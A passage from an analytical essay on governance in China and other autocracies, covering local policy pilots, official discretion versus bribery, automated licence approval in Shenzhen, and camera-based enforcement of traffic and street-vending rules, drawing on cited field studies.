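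Officials also tried harder during trials. Counties spent about 5% more in the relevant area of their budget while an experiment was running, especially if their leaders had good promotion prospects. Places that adopted the policy later did not increase their spending in this way. The central government did not fully account for such distortions. If a test county's income from land sales doubled because of a change in interest rates, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits.

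Overall, the effect of a policy on local growth was 74% smaller after national roll-out than during the trial. Wang and Yang do not estimate how China would have done without any experiments, and a trial that exaggerates a policy's benefits can still be better than no trial. But the ambition that led officials to volunteer for trials also made their results unreliable, much as it distorted the growth figures they reported.

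### Fewer experiments under Xi Jinping

Two counts show a decline in policy experiments. Heilmann estimated that provinces were running about 500 policy pilots in 2010 and about 70 in 2016, according to The Economist's *Pilot error*. In Wang and Yang's data, the yearly number of new centrally endorsed experiments peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020.

In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) identified 115,679 policies in 3.7 million documents and traced where each one started. Local governments initiated 82% of the policies in use in China's prefectures between 2004 and 2020, and the centre never took up most of these. The share of policies that came from the centre or had its explicit backing was around 30% until 2012, then rose to 42% between 2013 and 2020. Local documents also became about twice as similar to the central ones they were implementing.

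There are at least four explanations:

- Fear. The Economist argues that Xi's anti-corruption campaign made officials wary, because anyone who lost out from an experiment could accuse them of graft. Luo and colleagues found no link between how much a leader innovated and whether investigators came after that leader. Officials could still have been afraid, since they did not have these figures.
- Promotion. Before 2013, a leader who scored one standard deviation higher on policy innovation was 8.2% more likely to win promotion. Afterwards that advantage vanished, and a similar one (7.8%) appeared for quickly adopting central policies.
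- Reorganisation. Some ministries took control of their local branches' staff and budgets away from local governments. Wang and Yang found that these ministries then ran fewer experiments.
- An earlier trend. *Reform experimentation in China slows* (2018) quotes The Economist's observation that the pace was already slowing before Xi took over. This fits Heilmann's count of provincial pilots better than it fits the central experiments, which were still increasing until 2013.

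The evidence on promotion is the strongest because it shows that what leaders gained from innovating changed at about the time they began to innovate less. Luo and colleagues accept that economic changes may also have contributed.

Some scholars deny that experimentation has declined. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* draws on two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment and argues that experimenting has turned from a choice into an obligation. Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, write that the central government now directs every stage of experimentation and leaves less room for local discretion. In 2018, for example, it published 31 measures to attract Taiwanese businesses and workers. Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, responded with more generous packages, including 300,000 yuan for Taiwanese with doctorates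 who came to work there. Fujian's officials could improve on the offer, but Beijing had already set the policy's purpose. Officials ordered to experiment also have good reason to choose something that is unlikely to fail.

### Did central policies fit local conditions worse?

Luo and colleagues also tested whether central industrial policies suited the prefectures that adopted them. For one score, they divided an industry's share of a prefecture's private investment over the previous ten years by its share nationally. If wind turbines had received 6% of a prefecture's investment and 2% of the nation's, the prefecture would score 3 for that industry. A second score measured whether the industry's suppliers were already nearby.

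Policies that the centre had promoted scored 18 to 22% lower than purely local ones. These scores matter because a prefecture one standard deviation higher on the investment measure got 29% more industrial output from the same kind of policy, although the equivalent figure for the supplier measure was only 8%. Central promotion went wrong in wind power, which first grew in the windy north-west. After 2013, central directives pushed it into provinces such as Hunan and Hubei, where weak winds and poor grid connections produced "ghost wind farms".

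These results are weaker evidence for the value of officials' local knowledge than they seem, because the scores come from business registration records and national statistics, which a ministry could have consulted before issuing its orders. Local leaders presumably knew about the wind as well, but Luo and colleagues think many joined in to show loyalty. Software that paid subsidies according to such scores would not be influenced by career concerns and might have left Hunan out, if the leadership had allowed it.

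Competition between officials also did some harm, because prefecture leaders were less likely to copy policies from rivals for the same promotions, even when the rival's prefecture had a similar economy and its policies were likely to suit their own. Once a leader left office, the policies that leader had launched spread about 42% more slowly. A central computer system could spread good policies regardless of who had launched them.

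### Could software run better trials?

The case for automated trials follows directly from Wang and Yang's findings. China tested insurance against agricultural catastrophes in 14 provinces from 2017 and never extended it to the whole country. Suppose instead that software paid farmers automatically when satellites detected a flood. The centre could run the trial in four steps:

1. Draw 200 counties at random.
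2. Switch on the new insurance there, with the same budget per farmer that a national scheme would have.
3. Compare incomes and planting in those counties with the rest, using data that local officials do not supply.
4. Extend the scheme, change it or drop it.

In an automated trial, ambitious leaders could not volunteer, and no county could make the trial look better by paying farmers faster. The same software would run the trial and the national scheme, so the results should shrink less after roll-out. Automated trials might help most with standard social benefits, a kind of policy on which the older method had a poor record.

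Governments can choose trial sites at random without AI. Wang and Yang note that trials of cash transfers and small loans by the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action showed little bias towards favourable sites. Software mainly makes it harder for officials to interfere after the draw. It would do less to stop ministers from overruling the draw in favour of their old provinces. The central government also has reasons to avoid a random draw, since it has tended to keep experiments away from prefectures with recent unrest. And many policies, such as a new way of teaching or of settling land disputes, would still depend on people who could make the trial look better than it was.

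### Ideas that nobody would have tested

A randomised trial compares options that someone has already proposed. Central planners can list changes to an insurance scheme, but they are less likely to think of an arrangement that 20 families invented because they were hungry. An AI system could help by proposing thousands of options, including unorthodox ones. But if local governments use their superiors' AI models, as Chinese guidance encourages, their proposals may be very similar.

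Household farming raises a harder problem, because the centre had already prohibited it. No list of approved options in 1978 would have included it. To discover that the ban was a mistake, an automated system would have had to test the forbidden policy or leave the ban unenforced in a few hungry villages. An autocrat could instruct software to do either, but only after admitting that the ban might be wrong. Because Wan Li and the county secretary allowed household farming themselves, the leadership did not have to admit this until a good harvest justified doing so.

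The villagers and local officials also took the risk. If the harvest had failed, the centre could have punished the villagers and dismissed the officials without having to defend the experiment. When a central computer assigns a policy to 200 counties and the policy fails, everyone affected knows the centre chose it. An autocrat who worries about blame will therefore tend to test safe policies or hide the results of risky ones.

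How much a ruler would lose by automating depends on whether officials still take such risks. China's leaders stopped rewarding local innovation in about 2013 without the help of software, so automating a county government now would displace fewer experimenters than it would have in 1978. But the change in promotions took only about three years to show in the data, which suggests that a later leader could revive experimentation fairly quickly. That would be much harder if software had already replaced the officials the leader wanted to encourage.

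## When is an official's discretion local knowledge, and when is it corruption?

The county secretary who tolerated banned household farming in Xiaogang used the same discretion as a clerk who sells a permit. Both chose not to apply a rule, and their decisions look alike to officials in the capital.

Luo Meiying (2014), a Chinese legal scholar, describes farmers in Jiangsu and Zhejiang who wanted to take in paying guests. The police required protection against burglars and the fire service required clear exits, so some farmers put bars on their windows for the police and took them down for the fire service. A guesthouse like this stays open only if an official makes an exception. The inspector who approves it may know that the house has a good back door, or may have accepted a carton of cigarettes as a bribe. An official who knows that a guesthouse is safe can also take a bribe to approve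 it.

Officials have similar discretion in inspections and government purchasing. An environmental inspector chooses which factories to visit, and a purchasing officer decides how to describe the printer a school needs.

### When discretion pays

Discretion helps the ruler when the benefit from the official's private information exceeds the harm from the official's private interests. Suppose an official makes k good exceptions a year, each worth v to the ruler, and sells s bad ones, each doing the ruler h of harm. Discretion then helps the ruler if kv is greater than sh.

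Suppose two officials each handle 1,000 applications a year, including 50 from harmless businesses that would be rejected under the written rule. Approving one of those 50 anyway is worth 10,000 yuan in taxes and jobs, and a dangerous business that bribes its way to a permit costs 30,000 yuan.

| | Official A, 20 years in the township | Official B, arrived last year |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless businesses rescued from the rule | 40 | 10 |
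| Gain to the ruler | 400,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Permits sold to dangerous businesses | 5 | 20 |
| Loss to the ruler | 150,000 yuan | 600,000 yuan |
| Net effect of discretion | +250,000 yuan | −500,000 yuan |

The ruler should give A discretion and hold B to the rule, but usually cannot tell the two kinds of official apart. If half the officials are like A and half are like B, allowing discretion loses an average of 125,000 yuan per official, and software that applies the rule in every case would do better. Discretion breaks even when two-thirds of officials are like A.

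If inspectors check a random sample of businesses afterwards and this halves the number of permits sold, discretion is worth keeping once at least 38% of officials are like A. Better data would weaken the case for discretion. If software could draw on records that settle 40 of the 50 awkward cases, A would have only ten left to judge. Spotting eight of them would bring in 80,000 yuan, less than the same 150,000 yuan of losses, so even A's discretion would no longer be worth keeping.

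In the example, the official who knows more is also more honest, which need not be true. Someone who has spent 20 years in a township also has more friends and relatives there, which is why China posts leading cadres away from home. The example also assumes that the rule enforces itself, but in most governments other officials enforce it.

### Inspectors in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* estimated how much an inspector's judgement was worth in Gujarat, a state in democratic India. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections between 2009 and 2011. Each of the 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, so the regulator could not choose where the extra visits went. The other 479 plants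 continued as before.

The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that compliance rose only slightly. Random visits caught fewer extreme violators than visits the regulator chose. On its own, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated by simulation that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

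This is good evidence that discretion can reflect knowledge, but weaker evidence about corruption, because the simulation assumes a regulator that wants to reduce pollution as much as possible. The regulator's information was poor, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Greenstone (2013), in a policy brief on the same state, warns that the regulator's own staff may have reasons to under-report pollution and recommends independent checks. Software that chose plants at random would waste most of its visits, but with untampered sensor readings it might well choose better than the inspectors.

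### Buyers in Punjab

A purchasing officer in Punjab, Pakistan, needs approval from a government auditor before a supplier gets paid. Pakistan had an elected government at the time of the study, although the army held a great deal of power. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment run with the provincial government and about 600 purchasing officers. The researchers randomly gave some officers more freedom from the auditors, some a bonus for good performance, some both, and some neither.

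Giving officers more freedom, without bonuses, cut the prices they paid for comparable goods by about 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was larger where the auditor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average and worked mainly where the auditor was prompt.

So the rules had left private interests in purchasing. They had also given a second group of officials, the auditors, the power to delay, and some officers had been paying for that delay in higher prices. VoxDev's *Autonomy* recommends giving officers more freedom and auditing their purchases rigorously afterwards. Automation has a possible advantage here, because an autocrat who replaced the auditors with software could presumably end the delays and keep the checks, but the trial did not test that combination.

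### Online auctions in Russia

Russia is the only autocracy of the three, and it had already automated part of its public purchasing. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million public purchases made there through electronic auctions between 2011 and 2016. The platforms hide bidders' names from officials until the auction ends, and the lowest approved bid wins.

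Officials still write the specification, set the maximum price and the deposit, and reject offers that do not match the specification. In 22% of cases they approved only one supplier, who then received the contract at the maximum price. Some of those markets may have had only one willing seller, but a specification that only an official's cousin could meet would have the same result.

Best and colleagues compared prices for near-identical goods. Many organisations had worked with several purchasing officers, and many officers with several organisations, so the researchers could observe prices fall when an organisation switched to a better officer. Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, in about equal parts. Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would save about 12% of spending, or $10 billion a year.

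The better buyers set lower maximum prices and attracted and admitted more bidders. Measures of corruption did not help predict which buyers were better, so part of the gap may be skill, which software could supply. The effects of a uniform rule also varied greatly depending on who applied it. When the government started paying winners who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid, prices fell by 12% among the least effective quarter of buyers and by 0.7% among the most effective. Some of the best buyers paid more. This fits the model's prediction that a rule disciplines official B but gets in the way of official A.

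### Instant approval in Shenzhen

China's attempts to limit officials' power over permits began well before automation. Successive governments cancelled approvals in batches, but Shen Kui (2014), a law professor at Peking University, complained that officials were openly cutting approvals while quietly adding others. Shenzhen has since tried to remove officials from many of the remaining approvals.

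Fu Chuangyu (2025) describes automated registration of sole traders in China. Face recognition confirms the applicant's identity. The software checks the proposed name against a list of forbidden names and the premises against a citywide address library, and the applicant picks a line of business from a menu. If the application passes these checks, the software grants the licence. China Daily (2020) reported that one applicant's licence was ready to download within two minutes, and quoted a city official as saying the process ran "without involving any human intervention".

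Other cities copied the idea. According to China Daily's *Streamlined government approval procedures highly efficient*, a development zone in Wuhan announced in 2023 that it had streamlined more than 300 services in this way. In 2025 Guangzhou introduced software that automatically reviews some workers' applications for local household registration, the status that gives a resident access to many public services. It checks age, education and social insurance records, China Daily reports.

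Shenzhen's household registration shows how much time this can save. The city introduced fast-track review for new graduates in 2018 and for other skilled workers in 2019, but applicants still had to take documents to the police, and the process took at least a week. In May 2024 the city put every step online, first for new graduates and people returning from study abroad. The quickest cases now take half an hour, according to an official quoted by the journalist 程.

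Officials can also work much faster without automating the decision. According to Shenzhen Government Online, the city's environment bureau has 60 working days by law to decide on a construction project's environmental impact report, which takes expert judgement, but it now promises an answer in three. China Daily's *Guangzhou Development District streamlines regulatory processes* (2018) reports that the district cut investment approvals from as long as 800 days to a promised 34, mainly by reorganising the procedure. Shenzhen's 2019 list of licensing reforms abolishes some approvals and replaces others with a simple notification or a written promise to comply, which officials check later through random inspections. Officials can't take bribes for a permit that no longer exists, so part of any fall in bribery would have come from abolishing approvals.

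It is hard to tell whether bribery fell. Fu counts clean decisions among the benefits of automation but gives no figures. Liu Xing (2022), another legal scholar, reports that after police in Bazhong, a city in Sichuan, began calculating penalties by software in 2016, nobody complained and no review overturned a decision. But people who had bribed the police for a light penalty would not have complained either. For permits, the claim that bribery fell rests on the reasonable inference that an applicant who never meets an official has nobody to bribe.

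### Applications that do not fit

When Shenzhen consulted the public on its registration rules, one person asked for leniency towards older people who had spent many years in the city and paid a lot of tax. The city's replies direct them to other channels, which award points either for years of residence and social insurance or for investment and tax. In effect, the city had foreseen a type of exception and written a second formula for it. This is easy to do when many people share the same circumstances, and no official has to judge anybody.

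Other gaps show up only when an applicant runs into one. A kiosk inside a library, park or metro station may have no entry of its own in the address library. 深圳市發展和改革委員會's *深圳市 2026 年优化市场化营商环境工作方案*, the city's plan for improving its business environment, directs the responsible departments to give these places address codes so that firms there can get licences more easily. The departments are to work with the staff who look after each neighbourhood's grid, because the work requires knowing where each kiosk is. The city still needed this simple kind of local knowledge about eight years after instant approval began. Once a kiosk has a code, the software can use it for every later tenant.

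Fu describes a case in which software marked a car in Shenzhen as due for scrapping, and the vehicle office cancelled its number plates without notifying the owner. The court called this a minor procedural fault and let the cancellation stand. Liu describes a stricter ruling in Zhuhai, where the law allowed a fine of 200 to 500 yuan for drivers who block traffic after an accident, but the police platform always charged 500. The police argued that they could not change a setting on a provincial system. The court still ruled the fine unlawful because the police had not considered the circumstances.

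These cases do not show how many applicants give up without complaining, and the cities publish processing times far more readily than refusal figures. A ruler would want the refusal figures too, since refusing a licence to a viable shop costs tax revenue whether or not the owner complains.

### Where the bribes would go

Xi'an's 2023 guidance, which Fu quotes, lists the conditions for automatic approval: the task should be simple, the documents should come from shared databases or be easy for a machine to read, the standard should be clear, and nobody should need to visit the site. Liu makes a similar point using the public administration scholar Justin Bullock's scheme, which sorts official tasks by how often cases depart from the normal procedure and how easily they can be analysed.

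When cases vary little, there is hardly anything for an official's knowledge to correct, so k is small in the model. Facts that can be checked in another agency's records are also hard for either the applicant or the official to falsify. A social insurance record, for example, comes from years of payments, so an applicant can't produce one overnight with a friendly clerk's help. When both conditions hold, the official's discretion gives the ruler almost no benefit and mainly creates opportunities for bribery.

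Most real systems are only partly automated, and bribes can still work where people make the decisions. In Shenzhen, people the city recognises as "high-level talent" qualify for instant household registration, but officials must first certify them. If applicants used to bribe clerks at the registration counter, they would now bribe the officials who certify talent. In Nanjing, police officers tick the circumstances of an offence and software calculates the penalty, so a corrupt officer would tick the wrong boxes. The designers seem to have expected this, because an officer whose proposal has been turned down cannot change the result by going back and altering the ticks. Russian buyers cannot see the bidders' names, but they can still write the specification to suit a particular bidder.

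Automating routine decisions can make the remaining exceptions more corrupt on average, because software handles the harmless cases and leaves officials with people who have unusual circumstances or something to hide. Dishonest officials can then demand larger bribes, although honest ones are also more useful than before.

Bribes could also shift to whoever sets the parameters. Liu notes that private firms often write the software and treat it as a trade secret. A programmer bribed to add a warehouse district to the approved addresses changes the result for everyone there, whereas a clerk can sell only one permit at a time. Even without bribery, a city that relies on income from traffic fines has a reason to leave a setting at the maximum. However, each change to the code can leave a dated record.

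The public may suspect manipulation even where there is none. In 2019, buyers in Hangzhou noticed long runs of consecutive numbers among the winners of a lottery for new flats. The dispute died down only after a forensic institute examined the draw. A ruler who wants political credit for clean software may need an outside examiner the public trusts, and autocracies tend to have few.

### A test for any permit

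A reviewer could start by drawing 200 past applications at random, including refusals, and sending someone with no stake in them to see what the applicants actually do. The reviewer could then count how many the written rule decided wrongly. If there are only one or two, automation loses little, and a simple appeal can deal with them.

If there are many, the next question is which fact would have led to the right decision, and whether it could come from a record or instrument that neither the applicant nor the local office controls. An address library can include a kiosk's location, but not whether a neighbourhood will put up with a karaoke bar.

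A researcher can test officials' past exceptions by comparing the businesses that received them, a year or two later, with businesses that met the rule from the start. If the two groups have about the same record of fires, complaints and unpaid taxes, and applicants without money or relatives in government got exceptions as often as others, the officials were using local knowledge. If the businesses given exceptions had more of these problems, or most exceptions came through the same middleman, the officials were selling permits.

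A sole trader's licence for an online shop passes the first step, so software can handle it. A farmhouse hotel needs the third step, because no database shows whether its back door opens at night. But if an inspector quietly ignores the window bars, there is no record to compare. Before exceptions could be compared, the ruler would have to let officials write them down without punishing them.

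## What happens to tolerated rule-breaking when cameras enforce the rules?

An inspector who ignores the bars on a farmhouse window makes a single exception, but officials also tolerate whole categories of offence for years. Holland, in *Forbearance*, stresses that this forbearance is intentional and revocable. A city shows forbearance only if it has enough police to clear its pavements and chooses not to, and it can reverse that choice at any time without changing the law.

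### Why a ruler would leave a law unenforced

Holland studied street vending and squatting in Latin American cities with elected politicians. Where social programmes were small or badly targeted, politicians could win poor people's votes by letting them sell in the street or build on land they did not own. Holland calls this an informal welfare policy. It needs no budget, and the people who benefit stay dependent on whoever grants it. An autocrat may consider that dependence an advantage, but Holland, in an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, counted it among the drawbacks because politicians can withdraw a favour at any time.

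Rulers who do not need votes can reward supporters by letting them break rules. *In the Shadows* (Fabbe, Hartnett and Monroe, 2019) draws on a survey of more than 3,800 small firms in Jordan, a monarchy. Untaxed informal businesses were more common in districts where more people worked for the state. In interviews, owners described how family ties to public employees kept this leniency within the regime's circle. This form of welfare cost the state tax revenue in those districts.

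However, some rulers manage without it. *From protection to repression* found that street vending in Kampala, Uganda's capital, flourished while politicians had to compete for support in the city, and declined sharply once the ruling movement monopolised power there. Africa Is Country's *The politics of class from above* (2025) also cautions that regime type alone may not decide how governments treat informal workers.

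### Nine o'clock in Nanjing

In China, city-management officers, or *chengguan*, keep vendors off the streets. Beijing set up the first team in 1997, and more than 300 cities had one by 2010. Officers can fine vendors and confiscate their goods, which led to hundreds of violent clashes in the 2000s. In many places, vendors now wheel their carts round the corner when the officers' van arrives and return when it has gone, and neither side expects to win this chase. Since about 2016 China's housing ministry has promoted a guideline called "721", under which officers should solve 70% of problems through service, 20% through management and only 10% through enforcement. The percentages are more a slogan than a measurement, but they amount to official advice not to punish most offences.

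For *Modes of Governance of Street Food Vending in Nanjing, China* (2019), Dai, Zhong and Scott interviewed 12 vendors at three illegal vending spots in one suburb.

| Spot | Who sold there | What the officers did |
|---|---|---|
| A, on a busy street | Vendors who stopped briefly and fled when officers came | Scolded them, photographed them and made them leave |
| B, an alley by a food market | Migrants from other cities | Ignored them, while the market's managers charged each 1 yuan a day |
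| C, on the same street as A | Former farmers whose land the city had taken | Let them sell before 9am and after 5pm |

At about nine each morning, officers arrived at spot C and stood chatting a few feet from the vendors. Nobody gave an order. The vendors slowly packed up and cleared away their litter, and then both groups left.

The vendors thought the city owed them this. It had taken their land in the early 1990s, when compensation was poor. One said a family of seven had received two flats and would get seven today. Another, aged 77, was supporting a grandson and a wife with lymphoma, whose living allowance was 800 yuan a month. Letting these people sell vegetables cost the city very little. It also reduced complaints to higher authorities, which could have hurt the subdistrict's performance rating.

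Many of the officers were themselves children of farmers who had lost their land. One vendor said the officers gave warning when higher-level inspectors were coming, so that the vendor could hide. Like much local flexibility in China, the arrangement depended on deceiving superiors. But this account comes from eight vendors at one spot, and Dai and colleagues do not claim that such arrangements are common across China.

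The central authorities have also chosen to tolerate rule-breaking. In May 2020, with the economy shrinking, the Party office that rates "civilised cities" stopped counting street vending against them for that year, according to The Young Reporter. *Street stalls saved Guangzhou in 2020; then what?* (Huang, 2026), an essay in a student publication, cites research from Sun Yat-sen University that found the number of mobile vendors in Guangzhou grew by nearly 50% in the second half of 2020, and that more than 60% were migrant workers who had lost their jobs. From 2021 the city dismantled its temporary vending zones and went back to chasing vendors.

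Software could easily copy the 2020 policy, because a city can stop its cameras from flagging carts and start again a year later. The arrangement at spot C is harder to copy, because a programmer could allow sales there before nine but would first have to learn why C deserved it and A did not. If the cameras sent their pictures straight to the officers' superiors, a warning before inspections would no longer help.

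### A fork in the motorway

Traffic cameras can catch offences without an officer present. On 18 March 2020, police in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province, switched on a camera at a Y-shaped motorway fork. *Traffic police fix fork in Foshan freeway* (Zheng, 2021) cites police figures that it had recorded 184,373 violations by 1 April 2021, mostly illegal lane changes. Police denied online claims that the camera had caught more than 624,000 drivers and brought in 120 million yuan. At the usual fine of 200 yuan, the violations police counted would bring in about 37 million yuan if every one led to a fine.

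鲁, 刘 and 毛 (2021), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, visited the fork. The markings before it showed every lane going straight on, and drivers had no warning to change lanes early. Lorries had to keep to the two right-hand lanes, so a lorry driver heading for the city of Jiangmen had to change lanes several hundred metres before the fork or cross a solid line. The markings had passed inspection under the national standard. A camera had stood at the same spot, under another name, since at least 2017.

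Even this camera may have caught only a small share of offenders. A drone video that spread online showed 27 vehicles breaking the rules there in three minutes. That rate would produce 540 violations in an hour, more than the camera recorded on an average day, though the video may have shown an unusually bad moment.

The road was fixed quickly once the story had spread. The province sent a task force, and on 12 April the motorway company began repainting. It added a dotted line where drivers could cross, put signs and markings at several points over the last three kilometres, and let lorries leave the right-hand lanes a kilometre before the fork. The authorities already had the information they needed to do this. They had been counting nearly 500 violations a day for over a year, but nobody had repainted the line.

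Han Deyun, a lawyer and member of the national legislature, told the reporters that complaints had not done so either, because most drivers pay the fine even when they think the markings are unreasonable.

### When the fines are income

Badly painted lines could also be profitable, because some Chinese police forces used to have private companies build their camera systems and repaid them out of the fines. In Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan, one company received as much as 39% of the income. In Xingping, a city in Shaanxi province, a contractor's staff sat in speed-checking cars with a quota of 50 vehicles a day and earned commission on any extra. Han said these contracts led places that needed 100 cameras to install 1,000.

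The road traffic law now requires all fines to go to the treasury, so the companies no longer receive a share. But the money still enters public budgets, and many of the old cameras kept running. At a motorway service area in Maoming, also in Guangdong, a solid line was so long that drivers had to commit an offence to enter. Drivers there had received 125,294 fines, worth over 25 million yuan, by the time the case came to light in 2017. The authorities did not remove the camera until 2019.

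A city that depends on income from a traffic camera has a reason not to change the road the camera monitors. This may be a worse problem for the central government than officers who take bribes, because drivers blame the government for camera fines but blame a bribe on the individual officer.

### Article 41

China's legislature had already tightened the rules on cameras before the Foshan story broke. It revised the law on administrative penalties in January 2021, and the new version took effect that July, according to NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*. Article 41 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) sets three kinds of condition for using electronic monitoring equipment:

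- Before using a device, an agency must put it through a legal and technical review, make sure that its position is reasonable and clearly marked, and publish its location.
- Staff must review the recordings, which have to be authentic, clear, complete and accurate. An agency can't use an unreviewed recording as evidence.
- The agency must notify the person promptly and make it easy to look up the case and contest it.

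The first condition could have stopped the Foshan camera if somebody had asked whether its position was reasonable. The second probably would not have, because the pictures accurately showed cars crossing the line. A reviewer who sees only the picture has no reason to think about the road. Yu Lingyun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, notes in a 2021 article on traffic cameras that police have so many recordings to check that they have hired outside helpers.

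Drivers often have the local knowledge that cameras lack. In a 2024 appeal to the Guangzhou government, a commuter contested a fine for entering a zone that restricts cars registered elsewhere. The commuter had driven between Guangzhou and Foshan for seven years without such a fine, until their office moved and the new route home required a U-turn. The camera was just before the turn, so it recorded the car as entering the city when it was about to leave. The commuter asked the police to consider moving the camera past the turn.

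Such appeals can succeed. In Shanghai's Putuo district, 21 drivers complained that roadworks had left old and new lane markings on top of each other. The district's justice bureau investigated and advised the traffic police to reconsider, and the police cancelled the fines.

Li Qing, a legal scholar at Nanjing University, points out that Article 41 covers machines gathering evidence but not platforms issuing penalties. Drivers can accept a fine of up to 200 yuan on their phones without dealing with an officer. According to Yu, these systems have no option for reducing or waiving a fine, although Article 33 of the same law lets officials spare first offenders who cause slight harm and promptly correct it.

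Parking enforcement lost more in the switch to cameras. Under China's road traffic law, a driver who moves an illegally parked car when told to does not pay a fine. A camera cannot give that order, so courts have accepted a roadside sign as the warning. Yu thinks a sign protects drivers less than an officer's warning did. Yu also describes a speeding case in Hainan in which the court accepted that the driver kept offending partly because the police had not sent prompt notice.

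But Yu does not think cameras have removed much discretion from ordinary traffic fines. Police had already adopted fixed penalty schedules, so a roadside officer also enters a code and selects the matching fine.

### Fewer accidents

Cameras can also reduce accidents. In *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety*, Cheng, Dong and Pang used police accident reports from the mid-2010s in a southern Chinese city that now has about 13 million people. The city installed cameras at different junctions at different times, so they could compare how accidents changed at each. Some were advanced cameras, which record video constantly and use machine learning to detect many kinds of violation. Accidents near these cameras fell by an average of 8.3% compared with junctions that had no camera or only an older type.

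The fall in accidents lasted, and accidents did not move to junctions without cameras or shift from motorists to pedestrians. Cheng and colleagues estimate that advanced cameras at every junction with traffic lights would have prevented 1,190 accidents a year, including 379 that killed or injured people. But earlier studies of traffic cameras reached different conclusions, and one of red-light cameras in Houston, Texas, found no fall in the total number of accidents.

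The same estimate puts the citywide saving in vehicle damage at about 6.3 million yuan a year. Fines at the Foshan fork alone could have brought in nearly six times as much. This comparison leaves out deaths and injuries, which matter far more, but a finance office would notice the revenue from fines before the savings from safer roads.

### Cameras and street vendors

Cities have begun to use similar systems on vendors and shopkeepers. In 2020 Dali, a town in Foshan, connected cameras and loudspeakers at 38 trouble spots. When reporters from the local newspaper *Zhujiang Shibao* (2020) visited one morning, a stallholder put an illuminated sign by the road. A loudspeaker soon broadcast the offence, the regulation and a warning of a fine of up to 5,000 yuan. Officers could use the video as evidence if the stallholder ignored the warning. A town official said that officers had previously relied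 on patrols and complaints, lecturing first offenders and fining repeat ones.

Software can warn people, which Yu's parking cameras could not. But it gives everyone the same warning, including a landless 77-year-old farmer.

Officials can still enforce rules selectively when they have better information. Hangzhou, a wealthy city in eastern China, launched a "city brain" in 2016, a platform that combines data from across the city government. Lin and Wang interviewed ten grassroots cadres and three scholars about it between 2020 and 2022 for *Urban management in authoritarian China*. The cadres still enforced policy selectively, using the data mainly for policing and disease control because keeping order counted heavily in their appraisals. Health and traffic policing each had a special team, while school attendance, jobs and welfare shared one.

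Even the system's kinder uses may have served the same purpose. It monitored the electricity use of more than 350 old people living alone and alerted social workers if someone's use dropped sharply. Lin and Wang suspect that officials did this partly because they worried that a death from neglect would cause a protest.

The Hangzhou cadres were selective in a different way from the officers at spot C in Nanjing. They chose which problems to work on, but the interviews do not show them using the data to spare particular people. Lin and Wang also rely on few interviews, and many of the interviewees were reluctant to discuss the subject. Still, their findings suggest that a ruler who installs such a system will get more enforcement of whatever officials' appraisals already reward.

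ChinaNews' *Balancing Order and Livelihood* (2026), a state media report, describes street vending rules that took effect in November 2025 in Nanshan, a district of Shenzhen. Neighbourhood committees propose vending sites, a residents' council votes on them after consulting neighbours and shop owners, and vendors get places by lottery. Everywhere else, drones and smart cameras detect illegal stalls and report them to a platform, and officers clear them at once. An enforcement officer said vendors now know they "will be caught every time".

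The Nanshan rules use a good deal of local knowledge, but they use it at the start, when people choose the sites. They also ban sites within 50 metres of a metro entrance or 200 metres of a school or hospital, where many customers would be. Dai and colleagues cite earlier research that found permitted zones in Chinese cities were so badly placed that vendors kept selling in forbidden streets. ChinaNews quotes a satisfied vendor who won a place, but does not report how many did not. If many missed out, the district has lost a cheap form of welfare and will have to replace it or deal with their anger.

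### Selfies in Moscow and headscarves in Tehran

In April 2020, Moscow required people isolating at home with Covid-19 or its symptoms to install an app called Social Monitoring. It tracked their location and prompted them to take selfies at unpredictable times. Missing one could bring a fine of 4,000 roubles. By late May the city had issued about 54,000 fines. Human Rights Watch reported that the app had wrongly fined people who had stayed at home, including some who were asleep when the request came.

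Unlike a vending ban, quarantine was a rule that Moscow wanted everyone to obey. But the app fined people for not answering their phones, when a police officer at the door could have seen that they were in bed. These fines hurt people who had obeyed the rule, which gave others less reason to come forward with symptoms. The camera in Foshan similarly measured whether a wheel crossed a line, although the rule was meant to stop dangerous driving.

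Iran's rulers turned to cameras to enforce headscarf rules that much of the public refused to obey. In September 2022, a young woman named Mahsa Amini died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests spread across the country. In April 2023, police announced that they would use cameras to identify women with uncovered hair. They sent text messages to car owners, ordered repeat offenders to keep their cars off the road, and closed businesses that served uncovered women. By mid-June, they had sent nearly a million warnings.

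Cameras appealed to the government because it could warn women by text message without officers dragging them into vans. But many women in Tehran still went out without headscarves. In December 2024 the government held back a harsher headscarf law that parliament had passed. It probably did so in large part because it feared new protests, so the reversal does not show that the cameras failed. When patrols stopped a few women a day, officials could claim that most women obeyed. The cameras led to a million warnings in two months, which made that claim much less believable.

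People also find ways around cameras. A number plate identifies a car but not its driver. In China, the system treats the owner as the driver by default, and Yu describes a trade in which drivers pay other people to take their penalty points.

### Which rules are written to be fully enforced?

Lawmakers often set penalties on the assumption that most offenders will not be caught. If police catch one illegal lane change in 50 and the fine is 200 yuan, each offence costs the driver 4 yuan on average. If a camera catches 49 in 50 under the same law, the average cost rises to 196 yuan.

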